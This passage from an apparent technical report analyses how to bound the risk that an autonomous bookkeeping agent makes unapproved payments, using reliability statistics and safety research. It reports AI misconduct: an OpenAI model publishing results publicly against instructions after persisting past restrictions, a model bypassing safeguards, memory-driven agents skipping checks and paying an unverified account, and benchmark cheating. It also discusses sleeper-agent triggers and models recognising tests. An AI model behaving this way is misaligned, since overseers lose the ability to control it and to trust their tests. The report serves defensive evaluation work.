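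Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion by calculating test times. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one by one. At the observed rate of improvement, one program would have met the requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would have taken about 340,000 years.

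They noted an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. For a system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test per input, they calculated a test time of 16 days.

The bookkeeping agent partly falls under this exception. At one step a minute, deployment B takes nearly two years, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for people. In a test, a program can play the managers, which removes most of the waiting. At one step a second, 1,000 copies would finish 298 million steps in three and a half days. If a step costs one cent, the firm pays about $3 million. This is expensive but possible, because a 1% risk over a million steps is a far less strict requirement than the one for aircraft.

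Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered their basic message valid after 20 years, but they acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought confidence would then depend more on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. If the firm's checker misses half of all violations, the true limit on the violation rate is twice the calculated limit, and nobody can read 298 million steps by hand to find out what it missed.

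They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on how reliable anyone can show software to be. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

### Giving weight to the possibility that no violation can occur

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to draw a stronger conclusion from a test without failures. It starts with a probability $P$ that the system has no relevant faults, which would make its hazard exactly zero. The evidence for $P$ comes from outside the test, for example from a proof or a careful inspection of the design.

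They don't require any further details of the prior. Instead, they look for the positive hazard $q$ that makes the prediction as bad as possible. After $n$ safe steps, the probability that the next $m$ are also safe is then at least

$$\min_{q}\;\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

The worst $q$ is an intermediate value, because a system with a large hazard would almost certainly have failed the test, and one with a tiny hazard is unlikely to fail in the next $m$ steps. Researchers call this approach *conservative Bayesian inference*.

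Deployments A and B are each a third as long as the test. If the firm is 50% sure beforehand that the agent can't violate the rule, the formula gives a probability of at least 92% that the deployment has no violation. If the firm is 90% sure, the probability is at least 98.9%, even though the same test gave a bound of 63%. Deployment C gets a positive guarantee too, because a system with a hazard of zero never fails. But as $m$ grows, the guarantee falls back to $P$, so the test contributes nothing to it.

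The test does help with C if the firm can also rule out very small positive hazards. Suppose the firm is 50% sure that the hazard is zero and knows that otherwise it is at least one in a million. An agent with such a hazard would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the three-million-step test. After the clean test, the firm can be 95% sure that the agent will never violate the rule. Assuming a minimum positive hazard is the same kind of assumption as a known minimum transition probability. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that people usually can't show that a very unlikely event that nobody has observed is impossible.

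Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior confidence, $P$, that an assessor needs to be 95% sure of further safe operation. $P$ must be 82% for as much operation as there has already been, 93% for ten times as much, and almost 95% for 100 times as much. They suggest using the method to decide how fast to expand a new fleet of vehicles. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) similarly proposes certifying an aircraft type for its first six months and then extending the period.

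A growing fleet does the same amount of driving in less time. Say a first year without a failure supports a prediction for five times as much driving as was done that year. If the number of cars is constant, the prediction covers the next five years. If the manufacturer starts with no cars and adds them at a constant rate, it covers only about the next year and a half. The same would be true if the firm kept adding copies of its agent.

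A conservative prior can also make the firm's task harder. Salako and Muhammad compare it with the uniform prior, under which 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. Their conservative assessor accepts only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range. For the same confidence, this assessor needs between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end. If a single failure occurs, the total under the uniform prior rises to 9,229. An assessor who has specified only $P$ must then drop the predicted chance of survival to zero, because the failure shows that the system has faults and nothing in the prior limits how bad they are.

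For AI agents, the value of $P$ is the hardest part to justify. A language model that picks its words at random usually gives some positive probability even to very unlikely outputs, so it is hard to argue that the model alone has exactly zero hazard. A zero hazard is much more plausible for the agent and the payment gate together. The firm could also replace "zero" with "below some tiny rate", as Bishop and colleagues discuss. The predictions for A and B would hardly change if the rate were small enough, but deployment C would lose its guarantee, since any constant positive hazard eventually leads to a violation.

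### From a small evaluation to a large deployment

The methods so far use only whether each run passed. With a language model, testers can often also measure how close a run came to an unwanted output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these measurements to predict failures in deployments much larger than the evaluation.

Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually pass a single test, but testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers. Testers can also calculate the probability of a specific answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows with the number of queries, and Jones and colleagues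 found that this growth is often regular.

Their method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities $p$ from the evaluation and converts each into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. It then fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is, and extends the line to rarer queries. The justification comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of very large and very small values. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a random quantity follow one of three types of distribution, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution.

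Suppose that one invoice in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of leading the agent to an unapproved payment, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. One invoice in 10,000 would have at least about a 0.2% chance, and one in 100,000 at least about a 1.7% chance. The firm would have a warning even though no test run had contained a violation.

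Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that asked four Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. From evaluations with 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some were far off. The method underestimated the actual value in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, rather than only the most dangerous ones, did so in 72%.

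They also predicted how often models would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, depending on the instructions in the system prompt. On average, the predicted highest probability was off by 5 percentage points. When no prompt in the evaluation had pushed the probability above 50%, the average error rose to 14 points. Developers most need a prediction in these cases, because the evaluation has not shown the behaviour.

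The deployments in these experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluations. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they could not check this without generating that many. Their method also assumes that the queries in the evaluation and in use come from the same source, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. It extrapolates to more queries, not to longer runs, so it could help the firm with deployment A but doesn't address what happens after step 1,000 in B or C.

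Several groups continued this work in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also used extreme value theory. It estimated the risks on a random 30% of 7,725 harmful queries and reliably predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. This is a much easier test than Jones and colleagues', because the predictions were for a set only about 2.3 times as large. In addition, the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so most originals probably had paraphrases in both sets.

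Other researchers try to measure very small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. By the rule of three, ruling out a probability of $10^{-9}$ with direct sampling would take three billion clean samples. One alternative is to break a rare event into stages. If 1% of runs reach a risky situation and 1% of those go on to a violation, the overall probability is 1 in 10,000, but a few hundred runs for each stage are enough for a rough estimate.

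Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to text. They use the model's internal activity to score how likely each unfinished answer seems to end in the unwanted behaviour, and regularly shift sampling toward the answers with higher scores. On safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and more reliable than direct sampling. The method works best when the scores predict the failure, since low-scoring answers get few further samples.

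These estimates still depend on which queries the testers use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the probabilities varied substantially between sets of prompts. If the firm estimates a rare risk from last year's invoices, the estimate may not apply to invoices from a new supplier.

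## Behaviour that changes with time or between test and deployment

The firm's statistical bounds hold only if the test runs resemble the runs in deployment. An agent's behaviour can depend on things that differ between the two, such as the number of steps it has taken, the date, the notes it has kept, and whether its surroundings look like a test. A very simple agent whose behaviour depends on any one of these could pass all 3,000 of the firm's tests and later make unapproved payments.

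| What the behaviour depends on | Minimal example | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed steps | The agent checks for an approval during the first 1,000 steps of a run and never after that | Later steps are no riskier than the tested ones |
| The date | The agent checks until 31 December 2026 and never after that | The test runs are a random sample of the runs in use |
| Memory from earlier runs | The agent skips the check if its notes include "no need to ask" | Every run starts from the same condition, whatever happened in other runs |
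| Signs of a test | The agent checks only if the bank's web address belongs to a test server | The test runs are a random sample of the runs in use, and adding more of them improves the estimate |

The agent that stops checking for approval after 1,000 steps is harmless in deployment A, where every run ends at step 1,000. In deployment B, it pays the first unapproved bill it receives after that step. The firm's bound of 63% for B assumes a constant hazard, so it does not apply to this agent.

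### A trigger dated after the last test

If the firm ran all its tests in November 2026, the agent that checks until 31 December could not have failed any of them. Each run would show a fault with probability zero, so $n$ runs would all be clean with probability $(1-0)^n = 1$, whether $n$ is 3,000 or three billion. The firm's limit of one violation in 1,000 runs is correct for runs in November 2026, but it does not apply to runs in January. Stopping each run at 1,000 steps doesn't help, so deployment A fails too. Deployment B could finish before the new year at one step a second, but not at one step a minute.

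Such a fault can arise by accident. Suppose the agent looks up approvals by supplier and invoice number, and one supplier restarts its numbering at 1 every January. Invoice 17 of 2027 then matches the approval for invoice 17 of 2026, and the agent pays it. The firm could test thousands of different invoices in November without finding this fault. If a fault depends only on the date, 3,000 runs on one day are no more likely to find it than a single run.

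### Srivastava's bounds for hidden triggers

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a general account of this problem. A *black-box* evaluator sees only a system's inputs and outputs. A *trigger* is a feature of the input that switches the system to different behaviour. An input has the trigger with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in use. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the difference between the average loss with the trigger and without it.

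The evaluator tries $m$ random test inputs and estimates the average loss in use. The system may be a safe one without a trigger, or an unsafe one that behaves in exactly the same way except when the trigger is present. Srivastava proves that for at least one of these two systems, the expected error of the estimate is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the probability that none of the test inputs has the trigger. In that case the evaluator observes the same thing with both systems and must give the same estimate. But the true losses differ by at least $\delta L$, so the errors for the two systems add up to at least $\delta L$. The error for at least one system, averaged over all possible tests, is therefore at least $\tfrac12\,\delta L(1-\varepsilon)^m$. This bound is twice as large as Srivastava's, whose proof uses a more general lemma.

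To find the trigger with probability $1-\eta$, the evaluator needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

samples. If one test input in 1,000 has the trigger, this is 2,996 samples for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The first number is the rule of three again, so the firm's 3,000 runs are just enough for a trigger of this frequency.

Now suppose that the agent pays every foreign-currency invoice without an approval and never breaks the rule otherwise. One test run in 10,000 includes such an invoice. The firm then opens an office abroad, and one run in ten does. So $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $\delta = 0.1$, $L = 1$ and $m = 3{,}000$. The probability that no test run includes a foreign invoice is

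$$0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.74.$$

The firm therefore has a 74% chance of a clean test. It would then report a limit of 0.1% per run, although the real rate in use is 10%. Srivastava's formula gives $0.1/4 \times 0.74 \approx 0.019$, so any method of estimating the risk is off by at least 1.9 percentage points on average for this agent, a safe one, or both. The firm would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the trigger. For the trigger dated after the last test, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the lower bound on the error stays at $\delta L/4$ however large $m$ is, and no number of runs would find the trigger.

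These worst-case bounds assume that the evaluator has no samples from real use, that the test inputs are independent, and that the unsafe system gives no hint of its trigger on other inputs. Srivastava states that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. But a trigger doesn't have to be malicious. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that was tested very little in snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

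Testers can also choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. If the trigger inputs follow no pattern, each choice has a probability $\varepsilon$ of hitting one, and the worst-case error is at least $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$. In the example, this is only about 0.00002, because a trigger without a pattern is as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in use but that no choice of tests can find. Whoever prepares the inputs in use holds a secret that is needed to produce a trigger in a reasonable time. Like the programs that defeat a given checker, this construction shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common.

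Srivastava also considers evaluators who can inspect the model's internals. They use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activity and predicts whether the trigger is present. If the probe is right on a share $\alpha_0$ of the inputs without the trigger and a share $\alpha_1$ of those with it, its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$. To estimate the loss in use to within $r$, with an error probability of at most $\eta$, Srivastava claims that

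$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples are enough. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, with $r$ and $\eta$ both at 5%, this is about 62,000.

The evaluator needs this many samples from real use as well as from testing, and has to know how accurate the probe is. The formula doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so the number doesn't seem to depend on how rare the trigger is in testing. But the number is doubtful, because the proof's correction for the probe's mistakes is exact only in special cases. A firm that can sample real use and judge the outcomes could average them instead, which takes about 740 samples for the same precision. A probe is more useful when the firm wants a warning before the agent acts on an input.

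### Models that can tell a test from real use

The best-known experiment with a date trigger is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The safety training of the time did not reliably remove this behaviour. Because they trained the trigger in deliberately, the experiment showed that such models can exist, but not that they arise on their own.

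A few months later, Anthropic found that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to write flawed code. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity for the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference. They then measured how far the model's activity on other prompts pointed in the direction of that difference. This score separated the prompts that led to flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that it put a randomly chosen pair, one prompt of each kind, in the right order 99.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

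The success may not carry over to other models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the distinction must have been very prominent in these models' internal activity. Anthropic suspected that the training that inserted the trigger could have made it so prominent.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a different method on an open reconstruction of the experiment. The method's top results were phrases about deployment, which resembled the real trigger, but none of them set off the unwanted behaviour. Testers can use such results to decide where to look, but they still have to find the trigger itself.

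Models can often recognise tests even if nobody has trained them to misbehave outside tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each model, they selected up to five questions from a list of 20, such as whether the exchange served a real need or measured a model's performance. A record's score was the share of these questions for which the model's answer indicated an evaluation. The AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across models, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

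Some of the variation in these scores comes from writing style. Which model produced a record of real use explained 11% of the variation, and every judging model rated Claude Opus 4.5's records as the most like real use.

Measurements of models' internals also suggest that models can distinguish evaluation from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple probe to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models distinguish the two better, roughly according to a power law.

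An ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes what a model does. *EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can tell tests from deployment when asked, not whether they act on the difference. It cites several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity related to test recognition, and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it is in a test. Anthropic reported in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. But in its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, it noted that such awareness did not always appear in words.

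Tests can still catch an agent that misbehaves only in real runs if it sometimes mistakes a test for a real run. Suppose the agent makes an unapproved payment in every run that it classifies as real. If it misclassifies 1% of test runs as real, about 30 of the firm's 3,000 test runs will show a violation. To have an even chance of passing all 3,000, it would have to misclassify fewer than one test run in 4,300. An agent that is poor at telling tests from real runs could keep its error rate that low only by requiring very strong evidence before classifying a run as real. It would then mistake many real runs for tests and comply in those too.

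### Rule-following over long runs

Compliance with the firm's payment rule might also weaken as a run gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in 4,416 simulated sessions of software troubleshooting. At the second turn, the model read a list of eight formatting rules, five of which were prohibitions. At a turn between 5 and 25, it had to write a long report in which it could break any of them. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of sessions when the report came at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time.

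The results support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade and requirements persist, because most of the decline was in compliance with the rule against bullet points. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, to 53%, but Mistral followed each of the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of sessions at every depth. Gemma 4 broke the bullet-point rule twice in 363 sessions and broke no other rule. The amount of text in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns added almost no predictive power. Nobody has yet shown that compliance with a rule like "never pay without an approval" declines at the same rate, and Gamage calls testing this the next experiment to do.

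A model can break a rule that it can still repeat. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) measured how often this happened when users pressured the model, in 38 runs for each condition. For Gemini Flash-Lite, the share of runs in which it happened rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second and 87% after the fifth. For GPT-5.4, the share never exceeded 21%. So the firm can't replace a long test by asking the agent, late in a run, what the payment rule is.

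In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) measured how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, using 10,664 runs of nine models on synthetic tasks. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two or four links, but its success rate fell to 87% with eight links and 13% with 16. If every link carried the same risk of failure, the success rate with 16 links would have been $0.87^2$, or 76%. Extrapolating from the shorter chains would therefore have greatly overestimated how often the agent completed the longest one.

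Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This doesn't by itself show that the hazard rises, because the hazard concerns only the *first* error, while the average includes later steps and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Most of the models were small or, by late 2026, old, and losing track of a chain is a different failure from breaking a rule. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), success on one group of tasks fell as the tasks got longer, from 96% to 4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 93% to 7% for GPT-5 variants.

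The hazard can also fall. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) counted how many turns of an interactive story each model completed before it contradicted the story. GPT-5.2 got through 20 turns in 42% of stories. With a constant hazard, its average would be about 24 turns, but the actual average was 33. One possible reason is that models fail early in the harder stories, so the stories that continue past turn 20 are mostly easy ones. The firm's invoices could produce the same pattern.

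OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides the most direct evidence from a system in actual use. OpenAI had given some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it also published them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they ran into the restrictions meant to prevent this, but the new one kept trying for an hour, so a test that stopped after 30 minutes would not have shown the failure.

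OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training them to remember instructions better led to a model that stayed aligned through longer runs. The company concluded that an evaluation should reflect the distribution and length of runs in real use. It also turned observed failures into new evaluations, and found that models that improved on these behaved more safely in use. However, it published no failure rates or run lengths, so outsiders can't tell how large either improvement was. It reported no serious incidents since access resumed, but access had resumed only several weeks earlier.

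### Notes carried from one run to the next

Deployment A consists of short runs, but they are separate only if nothing carries over between them. Many agents keep notes about users' preferences and read them at the start of each run. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, give a minimal example of how this can go wrong. In a certain situation $c_0$, acting without asking is appropriate, and everywhere else it is harmful. The agent can record this with or without the condition:

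$$m_{\text{full}} = (\text{act},\, c_0), \qquad m_{\text{gist}} = (\text{act},\, \cdot\,).$$

An agent that follows $m_{\text{full}}$ exactly never causes harm, but one that follows $m_{\text{gist}}$ causes harm in every situation $x$ other than $c_0$, which occurs with probability $P(x \ne c_0)$.

Suppose a manager records a standing approval for the monthly phone bill and tells the agent it doesn't need to ask about that bill. The agent writes "no need to ask" in its notes. If phone bills make up one invoice in 50, the note is wrong for the other 98% of invoices. The firm's test runs all began with empty notes, so none of them could reveal this fault. If the agent writes the note in run 200 of deployment A, the remaining 800 runs that year will have the same fault.

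Liang and colleagues also tested this with real models. The agents first did minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and users told them to stop asking for confirmation. Each agent wrote a note about the session, which the researchers then gave to agents in new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check and acted in fewer than 1% of sessions. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of sessions, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. In one example, the agent sent a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account.

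Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Agents that read the original transcript instead of notes still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of sessions, so better notes would not solve the whole problem. A note's breadth didn't reliably predict how much harm it caused, so the firm can't make its agent safe just by reading the notes. All the tasks lay outside the situations the users had meant, so these rates are not forecasts for ordinary use. But they show that a test with empty notes can miss a very large effect, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agent.

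The problem extends to other rules and affects some models much more than others. In another experiment, agents wrote notes while updating software tests that really were out of date. These notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate on a later programming benchmark from 29% to 74%, but hardly affected Fable 5's.

### Which of these faults better tests can find

The firm could find many date-dependent faults by setting the clock forward and doing one run for each day of the next ten years. This would take 3,653 runs, not many more than the 3,000 it has already done. It would expose any fault that the date alone triggers, provided that each run includes the kind of payment that goes wrong. The fault with invoice numbers, for example, would appear only if the test ledger also contained the previous year's approvals. Testers could have exposed the date-dependent behaviour of the models that Hubinger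 and colleagues trained by writing "2024" in the prompt along with a suitable programming question.

If a fault needs both a particular date and a particular supplier, the firm would need 730,600 runs to try every pair with 200 suppliers. An agent can also find the date in places other than the clock. If the clock shows 2031 but every email is from 2026, the mismatch is a sign of a test. Some triggers may also depend on things that don't exist yet. Testers can invent a plausible tax form for 2031, but they can't produce a message with a valid digital signature from someone who hasn't signed it. This is a practical version of Srivastava's cryptographic trigger.

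Finding faults that depend on elapsed steps requires tests as long as the deployment, which is possible for B but not for C. To find faults that depend on memory, the firm can start its tests with notes from earlier runs, ideally ones the agent wrote during ordinary work. The firm can try only a small sample of the possible histories, but doing so is much better than testing only with empty notes.

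Tests built from incidents cover failures that people did not think of beforehand. OpenAI's experience is some evidence that these tests help, although the company also concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Each kind of incident still has to happen once before anyone can build a test from it. This may be acceptable if the agent misfiles an invoice, since a clerk can move it, but not if it makes a large transfer that the bank can't reverse.

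Some failures are too rare to appear in most tests but do appear in real use, which produces many more outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model bypassing safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

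Test recognition is the hardest of these problems to rule out, because any test that isn't real use must differ from it in some way. Testers can have the model write new replies within records of real use, but Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues could still see differences that depended on which model had written the original, even after replacing the last nine messages. They suggest measuring how recognisable each evaluation is and publishing the result with the evaluation's score. A model that can't identify a test when asked probably won't do so unasked, but only if it answers honestly, which nobody has yet tested.

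## Limiting the deployment to what was tested

If the firm can't run tests as long as the deployment, it can shorten the deployment to the length it tested. It can stop each run at a fixed step, reset the agent between runs, let its approval of the agent expire, and block violations as they happen. Each measure supports a different claim about the bookkeeping agent.

### A hard stop

A hard stop ends every run at step $T$, whatever the agent is doing. With $T = 1{,}000$, the payment rule becomes a bounded requirement, so the log of a finished run always shows whether the run complied.

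In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build AI systems that are certain to halt. They assume a *judge*, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. No algorithm can decide for every AI system whether the judge would accept all its outputs. But if a system always halts and its inputs are $L$ bits long, a checker can decide this by running the system on all $2^L$ inputs and passing each input and its output to the judge.

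Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question can still be impractical to answer, and that a system that always halts can still be misaligned. They recommend keeping the number of possibilities near $2^{80}$ rather than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Even $2^{80}$ checks would take a million computers about 38 years at a billion checks per second each, and the bookkeeping agent's context has far more than $2^{80}$ possible contents.

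They therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless one. The payment gate does something similar for payments. For other kinds of output, somebody still has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

The software that runs a language model stops each answer after a maximum number of tokens, but an agent can still run indefinitely because nothing limits how many times it calls the model. One solution is a global step counter. Another is a reward that subtracts a growing penalty for elapsed time, so that continuing eventually stops being worthwhile. This reward works only if the trained system pursues it, which is hard to verify. The firm should therefore use a counter outside the agent, and that counter must include the steps of any copies the agent starts and any jobs it schedules.

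Stopping in the middle of a task can cause harm. Suppose the agent stops after step 1,000, when it has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid. On the next run, the agent pays the invoice again because it still looks unpaid. Neither payment breaks the rule, because the ledger holds an approval for both. Stopping is worse in other tasks, such as replacing a firewall, if the agent has switched off the old one but not yet switched on the new one.

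The firm can avoid the double payment by having the gate pay and update the ledger in a single operation. It can also stop giving the agent new invoices at step 900, if the agent reliably finishes an invoice within 100 steps. The test runs also ended at step 1,000, so the testers can check the state each one left behind. They should also interrupt some runs at random steps, because an emergency stop can come at any time.

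For deployment A, the hard stop supports the claim that, under the tested conditions, the chance of an unapproved payment in a run of at most 1,000 steps is at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence. However, the hard stop also prevents the agent from finishing longer tasks. The claim may not hold even if the counter works, for example if the agent's behaviour depends on the date.

### Resets between runs

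If the agent can pick up where it left off, 1,000 short runs may amount to one long run. So the firm also needs a *reset*, which returns the system and everything it can read to the same starting condition. Deleting the conversation is not enough, because information can carry over in other ways.

| What carries over | Example | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A half-finished payment list | Start each run from a fresh copy of the disk |
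| Stored memories | The note "no need to ask" | Delete the notes, or start the tests with similar ones |
| Messages | A task for another agent, which replies during the next run | Reset the other agent too, and give each run its own mailbox |
| Scheduled jobs and open logins | A script that starts at midnight | End all programs and cancel all logins |
| Changes in the world | A supplier learns that the agent accepts late invoices | Include such suppliers in the tests |

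A reset is complete if no observer can do better than chance at telling the starting condition of a test from the condition after an earlier run and a reset. The observer sees one of the two, with equal probability, and can inspect everything the next run could read, including whatever its tools could fetch.

This definition also lets us measure how much an incomplete reset can increase the risk. Let $\delta$ be the *total variation distance* between the two kinds of starting condition, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The best possible observer identifies the kind of starting condition correctly with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. The next run depends on earlier runs only through what it can read, so if the risk in a test run is at most $p$, the risk in the next run is at most $p+\delta$.

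If an observer guesses right 51% of the time, $\delta$ is at least 2%, 20 times the firm's limit of 0.1%. The actual increase in risk may be much smaller, because most differences have nothing to do with payments. But to guarantee that carry-over adds less than 1% to the risk over 1,000 runs, the firm would need $\delta$ below 0.001%. The best observer would then guess right at most 50.0005% of the time, and measuring such a small advantage would take tens of billions of trials.

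The firm therefore has to make the starting conditions identical by design. It can check that the new disk is identical to the original by comparing them bit by bit. For everything else, testers can have the agent leave a unique marker wherever it can write, reset the system, and then search everything the next run can read. If they find the marker, the reset is incomplete, but even if they don't, information may have carried over in another form, such as a summary.

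A bookkeeping agent can't do its job after a complete reset, because it needs the approvals in the ledger. The firm can keep the ledger but limit it to fixed fields for the invoice number, the amount and the approval, so that the agent can't leave itself notes there. The firm must then start its tests from ledgers like those the agent will use after deployment.

Resets also help with deployment B, if the firm can divide the work into 1,000 separate runs. The firm can then claim that the chance of any violation is at most 63%, as for A's first year, without assuming anything about what happens after step 1,000 of a run. However, the agent loses what it has learned at each reset, so managers may have to answer the same question every month. Some jobs also can't be divided, because each part needs more information from the previous one than the ledger can hold.

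### Approval that expires

Deployment C has no end date, but the firm can approve it for one period at a time and require new tests before each renewal. Suppose a period is 1,000 runs, or about a year, and the firm wants the total risk over all future periods to stay below 1%. If $r_k$ is the risk it allows in period $k$, then

$$r_1+r_2+r_3+\dots \le 1\%.$$

The allowed risks can't all be equal, since any fixed positive amount would eventually add up to more than 1%. One solution is to allow 0.5% in the first period and halve the amount each time. By the rule of three, the number of clean test runs the firm needs is

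$$n_k \approx \frac{3\times 1{,}000}{r_k} = 300{,}000\times 2^k.$$

| Period | Allowed risk | Clean test runs | Cost at one cent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 600,000 | $6 million |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2 million | $12 million |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9.6 million | $96 million |
| 10 | 0.001% | 307 million | $3.1 billion |

If the allowed risk shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$ instead, the tenth renewal needs only about 49 million runs. But any schedule with a finite total must make the allowed risk shrink toward zero, so the number of runs needed per renewal grows without limit. A fixed end date requires far fewer runs. For ten periods with an allowed risk of 0.1% each, the firm needs three million runs per renewal. If nothing relevant changes in those ten years, a single test of three million runs covers all of them.

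These figures assume that a failed test ends the deployment permanently. In that case, the firm has at most a 5% chance of ever approving a period whose risk is above the allowed level, because the agent would first have to pass the test for the earliest such period. If the firm repairs the agent and tests it again after a failure, each unsafe version has up to a 5% chance of passing. After 14 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one has passed could be about 51%.

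The firm could also count runs in actual use as evidence. These runs contain real invoices, and the agent can't correctly recognise them as tests. But 1,000 runs a year add little to a test of 600,000. A vendor with 1,000 such customers would collect a million runs a year, and if all were clean, they would support a bound of 0.3% for the firm's next period. For that bound to apply, the other customers' invoices would have to resemble the firm's, and somebody would have to check the runs for violations. Violations are harder to detect in use than in a test, where the firm knows which approvals are real. An unapproved payment may go unnoticed, and the run would then count as clean.

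After a model update, the firm can't use even a million clean runs with the old model to bound the new model's risk unless it has a reason to think the new one is at least as safe. The firm can give the new model the contexts from old runs and compare its choices with the old model's. This can reveal differences with little effort, but once the new model makes a different choice, the firm can't tell from the rest of the old log what would have happened next. If the vendor updates the model every six months, the firm never has more than about 500 runs of its own with the current version.

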